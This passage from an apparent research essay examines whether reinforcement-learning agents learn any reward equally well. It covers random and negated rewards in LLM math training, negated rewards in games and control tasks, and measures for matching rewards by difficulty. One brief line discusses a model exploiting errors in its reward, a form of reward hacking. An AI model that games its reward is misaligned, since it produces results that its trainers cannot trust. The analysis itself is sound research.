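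The researchers also produced the habit without training. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, but the same change lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, report starting scores that are too low, and that training should at least beat simple prompting. By that standard, the coin-toss reward added only about 6 points.

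### Why would a coin toss help?

Under a coin-toss reward, GRPO's advantages average zero, so the updates should push the model in random directions. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping turns this random movement into a drift towards tokens that were already likely. Once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its old value, clipping removes the updates that would push it further, but not those that push it back. A token with a probability of 0.5 therefore tends to stay between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit applies, so on average the updates raise the token's probability. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, though individual runs improved or got worse by chance.

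Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got different results in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, scores often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculate that the random part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, but this is less convincing than the runs, because random changes largely cancel out over many updates, while a small bias in one direction adds up.

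Chen and colleagues think that the strength of the model matters more. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before its training became unstable. It also improved with clipping, whereas the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made no similar gains. To explain this, they calculate how much of the signal from a correct reward is lost, on average, when a coin toss replaces it. If n of G attempts are correct, the loss is

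n(G − n)/G

With 16 attempts, the formula gives 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or only 2 are correct. Each value equals the entire signal that a correct reward would have provided. The formula may help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination, the presence of test problems in the pretraining data. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer test, the Qwen model completed none. They also found that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the prompt format, since the base model did considerably better without the official chat template.

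To avoid contamination, they generated random arithmetic problems. On these, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance. This doesn't isolate the effect of contamination, because the new problems also required different skills. The correct reward also gave partial credit for nearly right answers, while the random one was always 0 or 1.

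*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of these studies, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. According to the review, they do agree that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

### Evidence from partly trained models

Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards can also help with newly generated problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints from different points in OLMo-2-7B's training on synthetic arithmetic problems. An early checkpoint gained about half a point from either correct or random rewards. At the end of the main pretraining stage, the model started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points from correct rewards but only 4.3 from random ones. Shortly after it began training on more carefully selected data, it started at 13.5% and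 gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards.

The effect was inconsistent. Four of the eight runs in that last average ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and produced most of the gain. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points, and only three versions gained more than 10. Mao and colleagues often report the best run, but a developer would need the correct answers to identify it, so the averages are a better guide to what random rewards achieve.

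They also trained two versions of the model on the same answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of the main stage and the other from shortly afterwards. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The difference must come from the models, because the answers and rewards were the same. This is evidence against explaining the gains only by how many correct answers happen to earn a reward.

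Another experiment replaced the text of each mathematics problem with random tokens. When the instruction to solve a mathematics problem was left in place, random rewards raised one version's score on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction seems to have prompted useful habits that some of the random updates strengthened. Whatever the mechanism, the model couldn't have learned from the reward which answers were correct, because training never used the program that checks answers.

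### Comparing with an agent trained on no reward

To find out whether an agent has learned a reward, we need to measure it on that reward as well as on the original one, and compare both scores with those of an agent trained on no reward. Let J_r(π) be the average return of policy π under reward r, π_r the policy trained on r, and π₀ the policy trained without a reward. Training on r then improved performance on r by

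J_r(π_r) − J_r(π₀)

The same difference under the original reward measures how much training on r helped with the original task.

For example, suppose a hopper trained offline scores 65 on the original reward after training on it, 60 after training on zeros and 58 after training on the negated reward. Compared with training on zeros, training on the original reward improved the score on that reward by only 5 points, and training on the negated reward improved the score on the negated reward by only 2. Most of the score on the original reward came from the data and the algorithm, so the 58 doesn't show that the agent can do well with any reward.

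The right baseline depends on the training method. In offline learning, the baseline is an agent trained on the same data with every reward set to 0, because pessimism still shapes its policy. An agent trained from scratch with PPO stays close to the random policy if it gets no reward, so a score that subtracts the random policy's return already accounts for the baseline. With GRPO, a reward of 0 leaves a language model unchanged, so the baseline is the base model, tested with a good prompt.

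A coin-toss reward is a useful second control for language models because it also shows what the training procedure does by itself. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls, and Agnihotri (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used one to test a reward from a model that judges answers. Random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance, so the much larger gain from the judge's reward was probably due to the reward itself. The effect of random rewards varies so much between runs that the control needs several.

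A small difference from the baseline doesn't always mean the agent failed to learn. If an agent trained without a reward already gets close to the best possible return, as happens with recordings of an expert, adding a reward can't improve it much. Comparisons between rewards therefore need data that leave room for improvement, such as the half-cheetah's mixed recordings or the diverse replay datasets.

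## Is an agent trained on the negated reward a fair comparison?

The negated reward looks like the ideal control for testing whether competence is goal-agnostic, and it takes only a minus sign to implement. The states, actions and transitions stay the same, as do the sizes of the rewards. The negated reward also changes smoothly between neighbouring states if the original does. If one agent learned to minimise the original reward as fast as another learned to maximise it, the goal would appear to make no difference.

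In offline learning, the recorded data limits what an agent trained on a negated reward can do. An agent that gathers its own experience can do as badly as possible. Doing badly is often much easier than doing well, so one of the two rewards can be far harder to learn than the other.

### A mirror image, but only at first

A return is a sum of rewards, so negating every reward negates the average return J of any policy π:

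J_−r(π) = −J_r(π)

This turns the ranking of policies upside down. The best policy for one reward is the worst for the other.

Methods like PPO and GRPO change the network's weights in a direction that raises the return. If the gradient of the return is g for the original reward, it is −g for the negated one. Two agents that start with the same weights and learn from the same batch therefore take first steps of equal length in opposite directions. For a small step size η, each agent's return on its own reward rises by about η|g|², so both start learning at the same speed.

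*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how PPO and GRPO normalise rewards, and this normalisation preserves the symmetry. Suppose two of eight attempts at a problem are correct. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, GRPO gives each correct attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If wrong answers earn 1 instead, the advantages are −1.73 and 0.58. The symmetry breaks if the training objective contains other terms that keep their sign when the reward is negated, such as a bonus for varied actions.

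After the first step, the agents have different policies and collect different data. In the one-number model of a pass-or-fail reward, when the chance of success is p, the original reward raises the log-odds of success by p(1 − p) on average, and the negated reward lowers them by the same amount. The table shows how long learning takes, in arbitrary units, if both agents start with p = 0.1.

| Target | Original reward | Negated reward |
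|---|---|---|
| Get the better reward in 90% of attempts | 27 | 0 |
| Cover half the distance from the starting return to the best return | 14 | 12 |
| Cover 90% of that distance | 28 | 95 |

Under the negated reward, an untrained agent already does the right thing in 90% of attempts, because it succeeds at the original task in only 10%. To close 90% of the remaining gap to a perfect score, it has to reduce that success rate from 10% to 1%, but the successes become too rare for it to learn much from them. Negating a reward can therefore make it look much easier or much harder to learn, depending on how we measure performance. In this model, the two agents' learning curves mirror each other throughout training only if both start at p = 0.5.

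### A lock with one combination

A combination lock is a more extreme case. The agent makes 20 choices between two options, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences earns a reward of 1, so random play finds it about once in a million episodes. Under the negated reward, that sequence earns −1 and all the others are optimal, so random play is right in more than 99.9999% of episodes. The effective horizon is about 20 for the original reward but only 1, the lowest possible value, for the negated reward, because almost any plan is optimal.

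Suppose a Q-learner starts with a table of zeros, always takes the action with the highest estimated value and breaks ties at random. Under either reward, it learns nothing until it first enters the combination, which takes about a million episodes. Under the negated reward, the last choice then has a negative value and the alternative still has a value of 0, so the agent never enters the combination again.

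Under the original reward, only the last choice has gained value. The agent has to reach that choice by chance again before the value can spread to the one before it, and so on back to the start. This takes about another million episodes. By the time both agents play perfectly, the one with the original reward has failed about two million times and the one with the negated reward has failed once.

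The two agents learn differently because the Q-learning target uses the highest action value in the next state. If the actions there are worth 1 and 0, the highest value is 1, so the reward spreads back to earlier states. If they are worth −1 and 0, the highest value is 0, so the penalty spreads back no further than the last point where the agent can avoid it. Negating the reward therefore doesn't negate the optimal Q-values, although it does negate every Q-value for a fixed policy.

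The near reward on the five-by-five board is less lopsided. Random play earns an average return of 1.28, while the best possible return is 8 and the worst is 0. An agent that starts with random play therefore begins 6.72 below the optimum under the original reward and 1.28 below it under the negated one.

### Ruling out one wrong answer

Doing badly can also require less knowledge than doing well. Suppose an agent answers multiple-choice questions with four options and one right answer, and can rule out exactly one wrong option on each. It scores 33% on average when asked for the right answer, because it has to guess among the other three options, but 100% when asked for a wrong answer, because it can pick the option it ruled out.

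The difference remains after adjusting for chance. Guessing scores 25% on the first task and 75% on the second, so on a scale where chance is 0% and perfect is 100%, the agent scores 11% and 100%.

The adjustment works if the agent either knows the answer to a question or has no idea. An agent that knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 62.5% when we ask for right answers and 87.5% when we ask for wrong ones, and both scores become 50% after the adjustment. But agents often have partial knowledge. An agent trained to give wrong answers could reach a perfect score before it could identify a single right one, and from then on its score would not measure how much more it could learn.

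### When it pays to end the episode

Negation causes a different problem when the agent can end the episode. In CartPole, an agent trained on the negated reward receives −1 for every step until the pole falls, so it maximizes its return by dropping the pole as soon as possible. Pushing the cart in one direction does this in about ten steps.

Adding a constant to make the rewards positive again doesn't help. If we add 1 to every step's reward, all the rewards become 0 and the agent has nothing to learn. If we add 2, we get the original reward back. Adding a constant is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only when every episode has the same length.

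Negating a reward can introduce this effect by accident, though designers sometimes use it deliberately. In *Learning to Learn in Simulation* (2019), an agent receives a small negative reward on each step so that it finishes quickly. Osman and Mańdziuk mention the same technique in *TD-GAC* for encouraging early wins in a board game.

Negating the reward can also make a difficult skill harder to learn. Suppose a simulated robot's reward on each step is its forward speed plus 1 for staying upright, and an episode ends when it falls or after 1,000 steps. The negated reward is its backward speed minus 1. Walking backwards at a speed of 2 earns 1 per step, or 1,000 in total, so the best policy still has to walk. But early in training, a policy that shuffles backwards at a speed of 0.5 for the whole episode loses 500, while one that falls on the spot after 20 steps loses only 20. Until the robot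 can walk backwards at a speed of nearly 1, falling quickly gives a higher total reward, and the agent may never learn to walk.

### Games that both players try to lose

Losing is usually easy against an opponent that tries to win. In the version of *Pong* from *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), a set of altered Atari games, random play lost by an average of 20.1 points out of a possible 21. Random play would therefore score 20.1 out of 21 under the negated reward. Losing becomes demanding again if both players try to lose, because each has to overcome the other's resistance.

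Give-away checkers, for example, has the same moves as checkers, but a player wins by losing all their pieces or having no legal move. Osman and Mańdziuk point out that having fewer pieces isn't in itself a good sign of winning, because an opponent can easily force a player with one remaining king to capture everything.

They trained ten players to evaluate positions using a weighted sum of 22 features, adapted from an early checkers program. The players looked four moves ahead and adjusted the weights by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for each position towards later estimates. Against opponents with random weights, their share of the points rose from 50% to 64% in under 200 games. After further training against stronger opponents, the best method's average against a separate group of strong players peaked at 57.4%. A third round of training brought no improvement.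 In *Evolution of heuristics for give-away checkers*, Kusiak, Walȩdzik and Mańdziuk also used evolutionary algorithms to produce reasonably good evaluation functions.

These experiments show that a program can learn the reversed goal, but not whether it would have learned ordinary checkers faster. The features also came from a program for the ordinary game, which may have put the reversed goal at a disadvantage.

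Antichess, or losing chess, changes more than the goal of chess. Players must capture whenever they can, and kings are ordinary pieces. Algeskog, Erngård and colleagues (2024) chose it for the AlphaZero-style program in *A Self-Trained Engine for a Chess-variant*, partly because forced captures leave fewer positions to consider. Antichess games on the website Lichess average 24.8 moves, compared with 33.6 for chess.

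In a tournament where each program played 192 games, their best version scored 146 points. The same search without a neural network scored 138.5. A player that moved at random lost every game, so random play is far from optimal when the opponent is also trying to lose. The best version beat the second level of the Fairy-Stockfish engine but lost to the third. The researchers didn't train the same program on ordinary chess, and the different rules would have made that comparison unfair anyway.

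Negating knowledge of standard chess isn't enough to make a program for losing chess. Droste and Fürnkranz (2008) used self-play to learn the values of the pieces in three chess variants, including suicide chess, which is another version of losing chess. The values were quite different from those in standard chess, and surprising in several ways.

Reversing the goal of Nim changes the best strategy only slightly. In the misère version, whoever takes the last counter loses, so the reward for every finished game is negated. The best strategy is the same as in normal Nim until a move would leave only heaps of one counter. The player should then leave an odd number of heaps instead of an even number. With heaps of 1, 1 and 4, for example, the winning move in normal Nim is to take all four counters from the last heap, while in misère Nim it is to take three.

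Normal and misère Nim differ in which player is winning only when no heap has more than one counter. That is true of 32 of the 3,840 positions with the five heaps that Zhou and Riis used, and 128 of the 645,120 with seven heaps. A network would have to learn practically the same parity rule for both games, so they should be about equally hard to learn. No learning experiment appears to have tested this.

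### Reversed and altered goals in single-agent training

No published study appears to have trained agents online on both a reward and its negation while controlling for difficulty. Several experiments come close in some respects.

*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested whether one agent could produce both high and low returns. The agent receives a desired return as a command and learns from its past experience which actions led to such returns. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the correlation between desired and obtained returns was about 0.98 across a range of commands, with results averaged over 100 episodes for each command. However, some agents didn't produce very low returns on command.

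The experiment didn't control for difficulty. Training concentrated on high returns, but the agent could learn about low returns from its own early failures. An agent commanded to get a low return also has an easier task than one rewarded for getting the lowest return possible.

Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Antagonistic Behavior in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to minimise a well-trained opponent's value estimates, without access to the game's own rewards. They conclude that an agent doesn't need those rewards to find an opponent's weaknesses. This objective resembles a negated reward, but it and the game's original reward aren't equally hard to learn, because the opponent's value estimates can provide useful information long before the game's result does.

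Other experiments change the goal without reversing it. According to Delfosse and colleagues, the original reward in the Atari game *Seaquest* favours shooting enemies but not rescuing divers. They had a language model write a reward for rescuing divers and trained PPO agents on it. The new reward worked, but they didn't match its difficulty to that of the original.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues did check the difficulty of altered games in a later paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), by asking 128 people to play them. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. But the alterations changed the games rather than the sign of the reward, and a change that makes a game easier for people doesn't necessarily make it easier for PPO to learn.

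### Language models rewarded for bad text

The best-known example of a negated reward in language models was an accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) trained a language model to continue stories in a positive and happy way, using a reward based on human ratings and a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model. A code change then introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward.

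This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model still stayed close to natural language. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write only such text, even when the story began innocently. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

The mathematics of the penalty helps explain how a small minus sign could change the output so completely. If the penalty has strength β, the best policy gives each text a probability proportional to

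ρ · e^(r/β)

where ρ is the text's probability under the pretrained model and r is its reward. Negation changes the sign of the exponent but leaves ρ alone. Suppose 0.1% of the pretrained model's texts are explicit and their reward is lower than that of all other texts by 8β. The original reward reduces their share to about 0.00003%, which hardly anyone would notice. The negated reward raises it to about 75%.

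The accident shows that a pretrained model can learn a negated reward quickly, but not that the two rewards were equally hard to learn. Under the negated reward, one kind of text scored well for every story, which made the task unusually simple.

### Language models rewarded for wrong answers

Wu and colleagues made the most direct comparison in mathematics. When they trained with an inverted reward, performance on random arithmetic problems quickly collapsed. This collapse was successful learning, because the inverted reward is 1 minus the original.

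But the inverted task was far easier. The answers often have many decimal places, and the original reward for an answer a, when the correct answer is b, is

1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. One of the problems has the answer 8586.00036544592. To earn the full original reward, the model has to get every digit right, which Wu and colleagues describe as virtually impossible. To earn almost the full inverted reward, it can answer 0. In fact, it can answer 0 to every problem whose correct answer is at least 1 or at most −1, without reading the question. The experiment kept the model and the data the same but did not control for difficulty.

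Some experiments reward one particular wrong answer, which is much harder to produce than just any wrong answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the correct answers in the training data with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. For a Llama model on mathematics problems, rewards changed in nearly the same way during training regardless of how many answers were replaced. In the other cases, replacing more answers led to lower rewards throughout training.

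The Llama result is the best evidence here that a model can learn wrong answers as readily as right ones. Choosing frequent wrong answers makes the comparison fairer, because the model already gives them sometimes, but it doesn't make the starting success rates equal. The training data also usually mixed right and wrong answers, so the rewards don't show how quickly the model learned each kind.

The effect of rewarding a wrong answer depends heavily on whether the model ever gives that answer before training. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label active if the model can produce that answer in its attempts, and inactive otherwise. With an inactive label, every attempt gets a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from it under GRPO. Similarly, *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can't exploit an error in its reward if it is too weak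 to produce the answers that trigger the error.

This makes experiments with random wrong labels hard to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) altered correct answers by adding or subtracting numbers up to 10 and randomly changing the sign. Training still worked well when 60% of the labels were wrong, but when 90% were wrong, the model did worse than one trained on a single correctly labeled problem. Many of the altered answers were probably ones the model would rarely give, so the experiment mainly tests how well training works despite useless labels, not how well a model can learn to be wrong.

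Rewarding a particular wrong answer also differs from negating the original reward. Suppose five of a model's eight attempts are correct, one gives the chosen wrong answer and two give other wrong answers. GRPO gives the chosen answer an advantage of 2.65 and every other attempt −0.38, so it discourages correct answers and the other wrong answers equally. Under the negated reward, all three wrong answers get 1.29 and the correct ones get −0.77.

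This may partly explain why Qwen models can improve at mathematics when trained to give common wrong answers, an effect that *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links to memorised solutions. A model's accuracy therefore shows how well it has learned a fully negated reward, but to measure how well it has learned to give particular wrong answers, researchers have to score it on those answers.

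## How could two rewards be matched for difficulty?

Suppose PPO learns one reward function in 100,000 steps and another in a million. The choice of reward clearly matters to anyone training the agent. But a defender of goal-agnostic competence can reply that the second task is simply harder, as a long maze is harder than a short one, and that competence is equally useful for equally difficult goals. Testing this weaker claim requires pairs of equally difficult rewards.

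The measure of difficulty has to come from something other than the learner we are testing. If we pick pairs of rewards that PPO learns equally fast and then compare how fast PPO learns them, we'll find no difference, because we selected the pairs that way. We still need to match the rewards, because otherwise a gap in learning speed may come from the task (for example, from how far away the rewarded states are) rather than from the goal.

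### Guessing networks at random

One way to measure a reward's difficulty without relying on a particular learning algorithm is to skip training. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) gave small neural networks random weights and recorded their scores. They drew 10,000 sets of weights for each of three network designs and ran every network for 20 episodes. If a share p of the networks reaches a given score, it takes 1/p guesses on average to find one that does.

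On CartPole, more than 3% of the simplest networks kept the pole up for an average of over 195 steps out of 200, so about 33 guesses are enough to solve the task. Oller and colleagues call the task trivial. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and loses a point on every step. Most networks got the minimum score of −200, and none reached −110, the score that counts as solving the task.

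This method takes little extra compute when only the reward changes. The random networks don't depend on the reward, so researchers can record the networks' episodes once and score the same recordings under any number of reward functions.

However, the method measures how hard a task is for random guessing, so once every guess fails, it can't distinguish a hard task from an impossible one. When Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021) trained PPO on MountainCar in *Policy Information Capacity*, four of nine combinations of settings averaged better than −100, so that task isn't impossible. None of their eight versions of DQN did better than −150. The method's results also depend on the choice of network. When Oller and colleagues gave each neuron an extra constant input, the score that the best 0.1% of the simplest networks reached on MountainCar fell from −144 to −200. They leave open how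 well their analysis predicts the performance of trained agents.

### Policy information capacity

Furuta and colleagues also use random networks, but they measure how much control a network has over its return. Policy information capacity, or PIC, is the mutual information between a network's weights Θ and the return R of an episode:

PIC = H(R) − E[H(R | Θ)]

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is the unpredictability of returns across all networks and episodes. The second is the unpredictability that remains, on average, once we know which network is playing. PIC is high when different networks reliably get different returns.

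Suppose half of the networks always get a return of 10 and the other half always get 0. The first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so PIC is 1 bit. If every network instead gets 10 or 0 by a coin toss, both terms are 1 bit and PIC is 0. The variance of the returns is 25 in both cases, so variance alone can't distinguish a reward that the agent controls from noise.

PIC treats high and low returns alike. A variant called policy-optimal information capacity, or POIC, replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable O, which is "yes" with probability

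exp((R − R_max)/η)

where R_max is the highest return and η is a temperature. POIC is then H(O) − E[H(O | Θ)], using the temperature that makes it largest.

Furuta and colleagues tested these measures on 13 standard control tasks. They used 56 network designs, 1,000 sets of random weights for each design and 1,000 episodes for each set. They then compared the results with the average score of a range of trained agents. The last column of the table follows from the definitions.

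| Measure from random networks | Correlation with trained agents' scores | Same for a reward and its negation? |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, rescaled | 0.14 | No |
| Variance of returns | 0.37 | Yes |
| PIC | −0.30 | Yes |
| POIC | 0.81 | Yes, if only two returns are possible |

Only the correlation for POIC is statistically significant. But POIC has a serious weakness, because it can't distinguish a pass-or-fail reward from its negation. When an episode has only two possible returns, a very low temperature makes O "yes" exactly when the return is the higher one. POIC then equals PIC, and no other temperature can make it larger. For the lock with 20 two-way choices, if each random network plays one fixed sequence and all sequences are equally likely, both measures are about 0.00002 bits. They are the same for the negated reward, which is far easier to learn.

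Another experiment is closer to what we need because it changed only the reward. Furuta and colleagues trained PPO in Reacher and a small maze, using 16 reward functions in each. Some were penalties for distance from the goal, some rose steeply near the goal, and the rest were sparse. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between POIC and PPO's score is about 0.54 in Reacher and 0.72 in the maze. This evidence is weaker than 16 rewards would suggest, because only eight are really different and the rest are copies of those multiplied by a constant.

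POIC reflected large differences in difficulty. When the target radius for Reacher's sparse reward shrank from 0.15 to 0.01, POIC fell from 0.033 to 0.000009 and PPO's score fell from 0.59 to 0.01. But POIC misranked some rewards that were closer in difficulty, and matching depends on getting those comparisons right. With a radius of 0.1, the sparse reward had a higher POIC than the distance penalties (0.010 compared with about 0.006) but a lower score (0.38 compared with about 0.52). Furuta and colleagues also warn that measurements with random weights reflect the start of training and may be a poor guide to later stages.

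The main argument for POIC is that it predicts how well trained agents do, but this brings back the original problem. Matching two rewards on a measure that predicted trained performance perfectly would guarantee equal results, while with an imperfect measure, any remaining gap in performance may only reflect the measure's errors.

### Using a simpler learner as the yardstick

The effective horizon does distinguish the lock from its negation. It measures how far ahead an agent must search before it can rank its options by random play, and it is about 20 for the lock and 1 for the negation. Using the best cut-off on this measure, Laidlaw and colleagues could correctly predict for 86% of the BRIDGE problems whether PPO would find an optimal policy within five million steps.

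But the effective horizon ignores generalisation, so it doesn't reflect whether similar states have similar rewards. It also counts only optimal policies as successes. Suppose an agent has to choose between two cells worth 0.900 and 0.899. Telling them apart takes about 10,000 times as many samples as if they differed by 0.1, so the effective horizon is long, even though an agent that picks the wrong cell loses only 0.001.

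We can avoid this second problem by running GORP, the search algorithm behind the effective horizon, and counting the steps it needs to reach a good score instead of a perfect one. This doesn't require a complete table of the environment, although we still need the best possible return to define a good score. GORP can also work on some long problems. Laidlaw and colleagues ran it on deterministic versions of seven full-length Atari games. It outperformed both PPO and DQN in two games, and one of those two algorithms in another three.

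GORP is itself a learner, so its step count doesn't measure difficulty in the abstract. But we can match rewards by that count without assuming anything about PPO, then ask whether PPO learns some of the matched rewards faster than others. This question is narrower than whether competence is goal-agnostic, but it isn't circular.

### Mirror-image rewards

In some environments we can match two rewards exactly. Take the five-by-five board and reflect it in the diagonal that runs from the start to the far corner. Right becomes up, and the near reward becomes a reward for stepping onto the cell above the start. The reflection σ leaves the start in place and preserves the rules of movement:

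P(σ(s′) | σ(s), σ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

This means that if an action leads from one cell to another with some probability, the reflected action leads from the first cell's reflection to the second's with the same probability.

We can train one Q-learner on each reward, starting both tables at zero and breaking ties at random. The first agent steps right and earns 1 with probability 1/4, and the second steps up and earns 1 with the same probability. After these moves, one table is the mirror image of the other, so the probabilities of the next actions are mirror images too. By repeating this argument at each step, we can pair every possible training history under one reward with an equally likely history under the other. The learning times therefore have the same distribution.

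The comparison teaches us little because this guarantee requires only that the learner doesn't favour one label over another. It would also hold for a terrible learner, or for one that never learned anything. Even people who doubt that competence is goal-agnostic don't think going right is harder than going up. Exact matches are also scarce. Of the eight symmetries of a square board, only this reflection and the one that changes nothing keep the start in place, and neither turns the near reward into the far one.

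Mirror-image rewards are still useful for measuring noise. If ten runs on one reward give a different average from ten runs on its reflection, the difference must come from chance or from a bug.

The guarantee can fail for a neural network, and the comparison then becomes more informative. Suppose an agent starts in a random state and can move to any of 1,000 numbered states in a single step. Renumbering the states and the corresponding actions doesn't change the rules of movement, so a reward that rises gradually from state 1 to state 1,000 is exactly as hard for a table to learn as the same rewards in shuffled order. A network that receives the state number as an input would probably learn the gradual version much faster. Because the two versions are equally hard for a table, the gap would measure how much the network depends on patterns.

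Researchers sometimes assume that two goals are symmetric without proving it. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents trained in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with goals such as holding a yellow sphere. The paper treats holding a purple sphere as equally hard because colour should have a negligible effect. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about the network as well as the world, because the agent receives camera images in which some colours may stand out more than others.

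### Same statistics, different rules

We can also match tasks on their statistics while removing the rule behind them. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) does this with a game on a seven-by-seven board of covered tiles. The player has to uncover all the red tiles and as few blue ones as possible. An agent earns 1 for each red tile, with a bonus for the last one, and loses 1 for each blue tile. Each arrangement of red tiles is therefore a different reward function in the same environment.

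Eight sets of boards followed simple rules. For example, the red tiles might form a rectangle, a symmetrical pattern or a shape and its copy. For each set, the researchers made a matching set of "task metamers" as follows:

1. Train a small network to predict the colour of a hidden tile from all the others, using boards that follow the rule.
2. Start with a random board. Hide one tile at a time and recolour it at random, using the network's probabilities.
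3. Go through the whole board 20 times.

The resulting boards were similar to the originals in how many red tiles they had and how often neighbouring tiles, or rows of three, had the same colour. Some of the comparisons for pyramids and symmetrical patterns were exceptions.

A recurrent network trained for two million episodes on each set did better on new metamer boards than on new boards that followed a rule. The 800 human participants did better on the rule boards. Three other network designs also did better on the metamers on average. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues had found the same contrast with an earlier version of the method in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020). In the later study, however, the recurrent network did better on the rule boards for rectangles and crosses, and people did about equally well on both kinds of symmetry board.

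Unlike the networks, the participants had no training on the boards, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. The metamers may also favour neural networks, because a neural network generated them and they contain only the regularities it had learned. The statistical checks covered only tiles close together, while a rule like symmetry links tiles on opposite sides of the board.

Even so, the results count against the idea that tasks have a single order of difficulty. If one set of boards is easier for people and the other is easier for networks, no measure that ignores the learner can rank them correctly for both. Matching on statistics is still useful because it narrows down the possible causes of a gap in performance. Here the likely cause is the presence or absence of a rule, since the board, the actions, the scoring and most of the simple statistics are the same.

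### Benchmark rewards are a biased sample

Even a perfect measure of difficulty wouldn't make a fair test if all the rewards came from standard benchmarks. Oller and colleagues note that researchers choose these environments partly because they are solvable. The rewards have often been selected too. In a survey of 24 experts by Booth and colleagues, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. Designers working this way would probably have changed or discarded a reward that the learner couldn't master.

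Atari games were designed for people to enjoy and get better at. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 48 of these games using only a curiosity reward, without the score. A network predicted a summary of the next screen, and the agent earned more reward when the prediction was worse. The researchers also hid the ends of episodes from the agent, because a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score in a game like *Breakout*.

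The curious agents still scored higher than random play in 75% of the games. In *Breakout*, hitting more bricks creates less familiar patterns, while losing brings back the starting screen, which is easy to predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lead players through new challenges, so seeking novelty tends to raise the score. In a few games, however, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than random play.

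If we negated the scores, the same curious agents would do worse than random play in three quarters of the games. An exploration bonus therefore gives an agent an advantage on the usual rewards that it wouldn't have on their negations. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) uses the game score to measure how well agents explore when they train without that score, because a high score usually requires visiting many parts of the game. This measure is reasonable for Atari games but would make no sense for arbitrary rewards.

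The XLand researchers generated their goals automatically, which avoids some of this bias. By combining conditions such as "near the yellow pyramid" or "not holding the black cube", they could produce more than 10¹⁸ different goals. But during training, they filtered the tasks. Using ten trial episodes each for the agent and the random policy, they dropped a task if:

- the agent already scored highly on it too often
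- the agent didn't reliably beat the random policy
- the random policy did well by itself.

With the full training method, the agent earned at least some reward in 84% of test tasks after 16 billion steps. Without the filter, it did significantly worse. When the researchers also removed a scheme that rewarded the agent for achieving a goal and then undoing it, it learned nothing useful.

The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, which didn't go through this filter. This is impressive evidence of broad competence. But the researchers limited the test goals to at most three alternatives of up to three conditions each, so people could understand them quickly. They also removed goals that were always or never satisfied. There may be 10¹⁸ possible goals, but they all concern a few relations between players, objects and floors, and none gives every position its own unrelated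 reward.

The scoring also understates the difficulty of goals that are hard for every agent. The best possible return was unknown, so *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* divides each score by the best result from a mixture of trained agents.

### A protocol with invented numbers

A better test would draw rewards from several families, including some that nobody would put in a benchmark. Suppose the learner is PPO with a curiosity bonus, and the environment is a 20-by-20 grid where moves always work and episodes last 50 moves. A computer can then find the best possible return for every reward.

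1. Draw 100 rewards from each of four families. "Reach a region" gives 1 in a small block of cells and 0 elsewhere. "Avoid a region" is its negation. "Slow waves" varies gradually across the grid, and "patternless" gives every cell its own random number.
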